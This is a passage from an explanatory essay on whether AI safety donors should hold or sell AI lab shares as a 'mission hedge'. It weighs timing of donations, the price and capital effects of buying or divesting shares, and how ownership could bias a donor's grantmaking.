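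When deciding how much to donate in December 2025, Kaufman imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. Another $100,000 would raise the charity's budget by a tenth if given this year, but by only a hundredth if given next year. With a risk aversion of 1, a dollar does ten times as much good this year, so the donor's investments would have to grow tenfold in a year to justify waiting.

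The advocates also thought early grants grow in value, much as shares do. A charity that can hire this year can train more people next year and use larger sums well later. Political work builds on itself too. The American Civil Rights Act of 1957 had limited scope, but it set precedents for the far stronger laws of 1964 and 1965.

Their argument about politics is a direct objection to the hedge. People who oppose AI regulation often own AI shares too, so they get richer when the donor does. The advocates put spending on AI safety policy in the United States at around $10 million a year, while people in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million to hold off regulation. If influence depends on each side's share of total spending, a donor's extra $10 million raises the safety side's share from 9% to 17%. If the donor waits and everybody's money triples, the donor has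 $30 million to give, but giving it still raises the share from 9% to 17%, so the 200% profit has bought no additional influence. If the opponents' money grows fivefold while the safety side's triples, the same $30 million raises the share only from 6% to 11%.

Influence isn't proportional to spending, and the advocates expected money to matter less once voters cared strongly about AI. That is another reason to spend before a crisis rather than during one. A policy group that already knows the relevant officials can act when an accident changes the debate, and donors can't quickly build those relationships with money from soaring shares.

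Finally, they argued that lab shares are likely to do best if AI arrives early, which is when donors will most regret not having started sooner. If AI takes longer, the shares will probably be a less remarkable investment. Mission hedgers can accept the first point and still favor holding the shares, because they want more money if AI arrives early. The two sides disagree about whether money received late in that scenario can achieve as much as money given now.

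### Replies to the case for selling

One reply was that donors will know more in a year, and a reader illustrated this with numbers. Suppose a dollar spent on the reader's favourite project today does as much good as $1.70 spent on it in a year. The reader might have found a better project by then, so $1.40 free to spend on anything would do as much good as $1.70 committed to the old favourite. Waiting then makes sense if the money can earn more than 40% in that year, rather than 70%, though 40% is still a high bar. Other readers replied that people learn largely by trying things, which somebody has to fund, and that some projects could no longer start in time if everyone waited to be sure.

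Another reply was about returns, and later events have strengthened it. Reports in late 2025 valued Anthropic at about $300 billion. A year later, the offer price implied a value of $1.1 trillion. New shares diluted the existing ones, but anyone who kept theirs has probably made far more than 40%. Owners who sold because they expected ordinary growth missed a large gain, at least on paper.

Waiting to give may not have been a mistake for the cause, though. If a donor's shares triple and so does every other donor's wealth, then with a risk aversion of 1, each dollar does a third as much good, and the larger gift achieves exactly as much as the smaller one would have. With a risk aversion of 1.5, it achieves only 58% as much. The donor has also lost whatever the early grant would have built in the meantime. Waiting helps if the donor's shares grow faster than the field's total spending. The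 shares have risen, but most of the new money has not yet reached charities, partly because of lock-ups, so a donor who could sell at the end of 2026 might still be able to give before most of it arrives.

Donors who sell lab shares can also stay invested in AI. The advocates suggested that people who weren't ready to give could move into listed companies such as Nvidia and Google, whose shares are easier to sell. One reader calculated that Nvidia, bought with a dollar of borrowing for every dollar of savings, had returned about 120% a year since January 2021. The reader admitted to choosing a favourable example, and the same borrowing would have been ruinous in 2022, when Nvidia fell 60%. The better reason to switch is that it spreads the risk over several companies and lets the donor spend at short notice.

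The third reply was that money may not be what the field lacks. On this view, some large funders could already spend ten times as much without waiting for their assets to become easier to sell, but they were held back by caution and the difficulty of expanding a team that finds and checks grants. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, made a similar point about the new AI fortunes in an Associated Press story republished by AsiaOne, saying that using philanthropic money is "not an automatic step".

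This weakens both sides' case. If grantmakers can't keep up, the flood of money may take years to reach the field, and waiting will do less harm than the advocates feared. But profits from AI shares will also be slow to reach the field in the early world, where there is less time to fix the problem. A donor who wants to keep the hedge has good reason to spend some money now on finding projects and training grantmakers, so that larger sums can be useful later.

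Donors who sell have reason to be careful about putting the money into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives an immediate tax deduction. American rules make these funds of little use for political work, so the advocates warned against them. One reader regretted putting a good part of their wealth into one the year before, because they had since decided that the best opportunities weren't ordinary charities.

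### One small donor and the whole group

A small donor can't change the community portfolio, so whether they should buy AI shares depends on whether the group already holds too much or too little in them. With a risk aversion of 1 and a need twice as great in the early world, the whole group did best with 56% in AI shares. The table shows the result for a small donor who buys the AI shares from the two-world example instead of the fund.

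| Share of the community portfolio in AI equity | Change in the good one small donor does by choosing AI shares |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% more |
| 30% | 10% more |
| 56% | none |
| 80% | 10% less |
| 100% | 20% less |

A small donor should put everything into AI shares if those shares make up less than 56% of all donors' combined portfolio, and buy none if they make up more. Their own purchases are too small to use up the benefit of buying more. The group as a whole should instead move gradually towards 56%, mainly by persuading the people with the largest stakes to sell some, because the portfolio would swing between extremes if every donor followed the small donor's rule. When the portfolio is near 56%, a small donor loses little by misjudging which side it is on.

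By a rough calculation, the group is probably above the target. The 2025 advocates thought Moskovitz might spend about $5 billion on AI safety. The calculation assumes that none of this is in AI shares, which probably understates the group's holdings, and adds the part of the founders' pledge that goes to AI safety, valued at the offer price. AI shares pass 56% of the total if the founders give about 6% of their pledge to AI safety. With a risk aversion of 2, the target is 29%, and they need to give only about 2%. The calculation omits Tallinn and all of Anthropic's staff, whose stakes would raise the share, as well as governments and donors with no AI shares, who would lower it. The group could be below the target if the founders give almost nothing to AI safety.

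A small donor with cash therefore has little reason to buy extra AI shares as a hedge, and could reasonably hold a smaller proportion of them than an index fund does. Anthropic employees face a different decision because they already own the shares. Each sale moves the group slightly towards its target and reduces the employee's exposure to a single company, but the company's match may make giving the shares directly a better choice.

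The hedge's value also depends on the kind of work a donor supports. Research that frontier labs value, such as studying the inner workings of AI models, may attract a great deal of Anthropic money. Campaigns to pause AI development probably won't, and founders who have promised their shares to charity can't easily use them for politics. If AI arrives early, those causes would receive much less money from other donors, so the hedge could still be worth having for people who fund them.

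## Whether owning the shares speeds up AI or sways the owner

Donors who fund campaigns to slow AI down would have the most reason to regret buying AI shares if the purchase sped up AI or if owning the shares made them reluctant to oppose the labs.

### Where the money goes

A company receives money for its shares only when it sells them itself, usually by issuing new ones. Someone who buys Nvidia shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not Nvidia. Roth Tran notes that some non-economists mistake this for giving the company money. But someone who joins a private lab's funding round usually buys new shares, and the lab can spend the money on chips and staff.

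Buying existing shares can still help a company by pushing up their price. *socially responsible divestment* (2024) distinguishes this secondary-market effect from the primary-market effect of supplying new capital. A higher price lets the company raise money later by selling fewer shares. To raise $10 billion, it must sell 100 million shares at $100 each, but only about 99 million at $101. Finance professor Jonathan Berk explains in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* that most managers expect to need investors' money again, so they care about the price even when they aren't selling shares. The effect is weaker for a company that can fund its growth from profits.

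A higher share price also lets a company pay its staff with fewer shares, but it does little for new recruits. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, companies typically grant executives shares worth a fixed dollar amount, or options to buy shares at the price on the day of the grant. The grant becomes more valuable if the price rises afterwards, but not if the price was already high. A donor's purchase therefore mainly rewards people who already hold the stock. Buying private shares from a lab's employees may matter more, because equity is more attractive as pay when staff can sell it.

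### Three cents per dollar

*When to diversify?* estimates that a dollar invested in an average listed American company adds three cents to the company's size. The estimate is based on data from unnamed "prominent financial economists", and probably comes from work by Harris, the founder of the Total Portfolio Project. *Pricing Investor Impact* (Harris, 2022) defines a "contribution multiplier" as the amount of company assets that an extra dollar of investor demand generates. When Harris fitted his model to earlier studies, the average multiplier was 3%, with potentially large differences between companies.

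The effect has two parts:

growth per dollar invested = rise in market value per dollar of buying × extra investment per dollar of market value

Some estimates of how much buying shares raises their price are surprisingly large. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) describes work by Gabaix and Koijen, who estimated that a dollar moved into the American stock market raises its total value by about $5. That figure doesn't apply to a donor who sells an index fund to buy AI shares, because no new money enters the market. Recent estimates imply that buying 1% of a single company's shares raises their price by about 0.6% to 3.3%, so each dollar of buying adds about $0.60 to $3.30 to its market value. Some economists think the usual methods bias these estimates by ignoring how investors trade over time.

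If the total effect is three cents, a company invests only about one to five cents more for each dollar added to its market value. This fits the older research that Roth Tran reviews, in which share prices had little influence on investment once researchers allowed for a company's business prospects. But Baker, Stein and Wurgler found in 2003 that prices mattered more to companies that depend on selling shares, as a young lab does more than Google.

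### What happens when investors sell

Economists have studied selling shares more closely than buying them, largely because of campaigns against fossil fuels. They usually measure how selling affects a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors. The changes are often so small that economists report them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculate in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that socially conscious investors in the United States raise the cost of capital of the companies they avoid by only 0.44 basis points. A project that had to earn 8% would have to earn 8.0044% instead. These investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth, and others are willing to buy what they sell because large portfolios of "clean" and "dirty" companies have very similar returns. Berk and van Binsbergen think investors holding over 80%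 of the market would have to divest to have a significant effect.

Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025) get larger effects in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* by assuming that many investors won't buy the unwanted shares. Index funds hold every company in fixed proportions, so a smaller group of active investors has to buy whatever green investors sell. The cost of capital of the most polluting companies then rises by 1 to 2 basis points on the mildest assumptions and 18 to 24 on the strongest. If green investors grew to 30% of the total, the rise would be 41 to 49 basis points, and share prices would fall by 6% to 12.5%.

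Managers' beliefs about their cost of capital may have changed more. *Climate Capitalists* found that green firms perceived their cost of capital to be about one percentage point lower, on average, between 2016 and 2023, after sustainable investing became popular. That is more than 200 times the effect Berk and van Binsbergen calculated. However, climate policy and green technology also changed in those years, so investors may not have caused the whole difference.

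Past divestment campaigns don't settle the disagreement. Roth Tran found no consensus on whether divestment from companies in apartheid South Africa lowered their share prices, partly because consumer boycotts and political news happened at the same time.

These estimates all concern a large movement, and most AI safety donors are tiny by comparison. A donor who buys $1 million of Anthropic shares at the $1.1 trillion offer valuation gets about a millionth of the company. By the single-company estimates above, that purchase raises the price by at most 0.0003%. A $10 billion purchase would raise it by about 0.5% to 3%, so the largest donors can't assume they have no effect. The effect could be larger while lock-ups keep most of the shares off the market.

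Making capital more expensive might not make a company behave better. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that polluting companies did more environmental damage when their financing costs rose, while cheaper financing barely changed green companies' environmental impact. An AI lab short of money might likewise cut safety research before it cut model training, although we can't infer this from a study of pollution.

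### The first dollar of divestment

*Analyzing divestment* (Christiano, 2019) is more favourable to selling. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that divestment can be a cost-effective way to reduce a harmful company's activities, and that the first dollar divested is extremely effective.

The argument starts with an investor who already owns the best ordinary portfolio. This investor has bought each company's shares up to the point where owning slightly more or slightly less makes no difference to them. Selling the first few shares therefore costs almost nothing, while the company still loses a little demand. The cost grows with the square of the amount sold:

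yearly cost, as a fraction of wealth = ½ × risk aversion × volatility² × (fraction of portfolio sold)²

Suppose the difference in returns between the shares sold and whatever replaces them has a volatility of 20%, and the investor has $1 million and a risk aversion of 1. Selling $10,000 of AI shares is as bad for the investor as losing $2 a year, or $20 over ten years. At three cents per dollar sold, the sale makes AI companies $300 smaller. Selling $100,000 makes them $3,000 smaller but costs the investor the equivalent of $2,000 over ten years. The smaller sale therefore shrinks the companies by $15 for each dollar it costs the investor, compared with $1.50 for the larger sale.

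Hillebrandt doubted that selling shares changes their price much, and pointed out that even if divesting the first dollar costs very little, divesting at scale may not be cheap. Another commenter in the same discussion estimated that, even at a rate of ten to one, reducing the output of the largest technology companies by 1% would cost about $10 billion.

Christiano's reasoning also applies to a donor who has bought the ideal amount of AI shares as a hedge. The last dollar of shares adds almost nothing to the hedge, so a donor who thinks the growth of AI companies does any harm should own slightly less.

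### When side effects cancel the hedge

In Roth Tran's extended model, the foundation rates how objectionable each asset is. Moving money into a more objectionable asset can reduce the donations that the foundation receives, increase the harmful activity, or simply trouble the foundation. As before, V is the good that one more dollar does and D is the return on the new asset minus the return on the old one. With the signs rearranged so that every cost is positive, her equation becomes

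change in expected utility = covariance of V and D + (average V × average D) − e × (L + H + U)

Here e is the increase in the objectionable rating. For each unit of e, L is the good lost because donors give less, H is the damage from extra harmful activity, and U is the foundation's own discomfort. The side effects cancel the hedge when

e × (L + H + U) ≥ covariance of V and D + (average V × average D)

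In the favourable two-world example, the right-hand side is 0.45 units of good for each dollar moved into AI shares. An average dollar does 1.5 units of good, so if lost donations were the only side effect, the charity would have to lose 30 cents in gifts for each dollar moved to cancel the hedge's benefit. With the cautious inputs from the portfolio models, which made the hedge worth about 12% over ten years, a loss of 18 cents would cancel it.

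Most foundations would lose little if donors objected to their investments. Roth Tran found that 64% of American private foundations received no donations in 2011, and only 31% received gifts worth more than 5% of their spending. The Gates Foundation kept its investment approach despite criticism from the Los Angeles Times. The risk is greater for a safety charity that depends on yearly gifts and keeps its reserves in AI shares. Universities, which depend on students and alumni, have faced angrier critics. In 2020, Extinction Rebellion protesters dug up a lawn outside Trinity College, Cambridge, over its fossil fuel investments.

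The damage from extra AI development depends on how much the investment makes the company grow and how harmful that growth is. If each dollar invested adds three cents of growth, each dollar of growth would have to do 15 units of harm to cancel the hedge, which is ten times the good that an average safety dollar does. A rough calculation suggests that the harm is far smaller. Suppose a year of AI investment, at $760 billion, creates a 20% risk of disaster, and a year of safety work, at $500 million, removes a twentieth of that risk. A dollar of safety work then prevents about 76 times as much risk as a dollar of AI investment creates. These inputs are guesses, but the resulting estimate of harm would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for the extra AI development to cancel the hedge.

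The foundation's discomfort is harder to measure. Roth Tran considers whether it reflects the charity's values or only the feelings of its managers. She also discusses William Irvine's ethical test of whether an act would cause problems if everyone did it. She thinks mission hedging probably passes, because the foundations fighting a particular industry own too little of it, even combined, to make it grow. The same is probably true of donors who buy shares in Microsoft or Nvidia, but it is less clear for the handful of people who finance a new lab.

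### A giant company or an early round

The table shows how harmful a company's growth would have to be to cancel the favourable hedge. The three-cent figure is Harris's average, and the other growth figures are illustrations.

| Investment | Growth per dollar invested | Harm per dollar of growth that cancels the hedge, relative to the good of an average safety dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Giant listed company | $0.01 | 30 times |
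| Average listed American company | $0.03 | 10 times |
| Private round, if others would have supplied 90% of the money | $0.10 | 3 times |
| Private round, if nobody else would have invested | $1.00 | 0.3 times |

A donor's effect on a private lab therefore depends mainly on who would have invested instead. Tallinn believes Anthropic would have found other investors anyway, but he accepts that the company may have recruited its first staff more easily because it could point to sympathetic investors.

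Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round because he did not want to signal that starting another lab was a good idea. The round valued the company at about $1 billion. One critic argues that most of Anthropic's early talent joined because safety-minded people seemed to endorse it. If so, a small investment could have helped the company far more than its dollar value suggests, and the average harm per dollar across $760 billion of spending would be a poor guide to the harm of helping start a new competitor.

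An early stake can also earn much more than the shares in the example. Anthropic's valuation rose about a thousandfold between that round and its stock market listing, although new shares diluted the early investors' stakes. That return might pay for a lot of safety work, but most early investments earn far less. *When to diversify?* recommends hedging with large listed companies, whose shares are easy to trade and where one investor makes little difference.

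### How ownership could sway a donor

Roth Tran also warns in a footnote that a foundation's staff might try less hard to fight a company if the endowment that pays them depends heavily on that company's shares. A donor who owns AI shares might similarly avoid funding campaigns for regulation, or keep finding reasons to sell later. One critic of AI safety donors imagined someone who would favour a pause in AI development only after their Anthropic stock had risen another tenfold.

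A modest bias would cancel the hedge's benefit. In the favourable example, the shares' advantage over the fund disappears if owning them makes the donor's grants one sixth less effective. With the cautious inputs, an 11% loss of effectiveness is enough. For a donor who buys listed shares, biased judgement is therefore a more serious risk than speeding up AI.

Defenders reply that the donor will give the shares away and so has no personal profit to protect. A donor can make this commitment binding by putting the shares in a foundation or a donor-advised fund. This removes the temptation to keep the money for personal use, but critics point out that people also enjoy having a lot of money to give away, so the shares could still sway the donor.

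A donor who is serious about hedging should also be willing to lose money if AI progress slows for a long time, because safety funding would then be less urgent. Employees whose salaries depend on the endowment may not find this reassuring.

Defenders also argue that ownership gives investors access to the company, but this is a poor reason for a large holding. Berk and van Binsbergen think that investors who want to change a company should consider buying shares and voting them, because selling usually passes the votes to people who care less. But many investors in private labs have no votes. Dai recalls that he would have invested through a separate vehicle whose manager held the voting rights, and FTX's Anthropic shares carried no voting rights. Investors who criticise a private company may also be shut out of its next funding round. At a listed company, a donor needs very few shares to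 be heard. When Roth Tran wrote her paper, owning $2,000 of stock for a year was enough to submit a proposal for a shareholder vote.

The evidence on how owners behave is limited to a few cases. Tallinn's published funding priorities have included speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch, either of which could cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money. So a large stake doesn't always stop a donor from supporting restrictions. Still, one critic found his priorities too complicated and too soft on the labs. Nobody can observe what he would have funded without the shares.

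Safety groups can face a similar conflict without owning any shares. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's financial figures suggested enormous sums would go to nonprofits. One early employee described a three-to-one company match on gifts of up to half of their equity. Under those terms, an employee with $1 million in shares could give $500,000 and Anthropic would add $1.5 million. A group that relied on such gifts might hesitate to criticise Anthropic, even if no donor asked it to keep quiet.

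A rule against taking money from AI companies wouldn't solve this problem if the group still accepted gifts from their staff. A stricter policy could limit how much of the budget comes from people at any one lab, disclose large gifts, and require the group to sell donated shares as soon as it can. But a campaign that refuses lab employees' money may have few other donors able to replace it.

Owning an index fund is a simple way for a donor to reduce the conflict. Todd worried about bias and lost credibility, but thought avoiding extra AI shares could be very expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% to 50% of an index, their shares would do ten times as well as the index. The cost is smaller if AI companies already make up much of the index, since their shares would do only twice as well if they grew from 30% to 60%. A donor who still wants more AI shares could let people who own none choose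 the grants.
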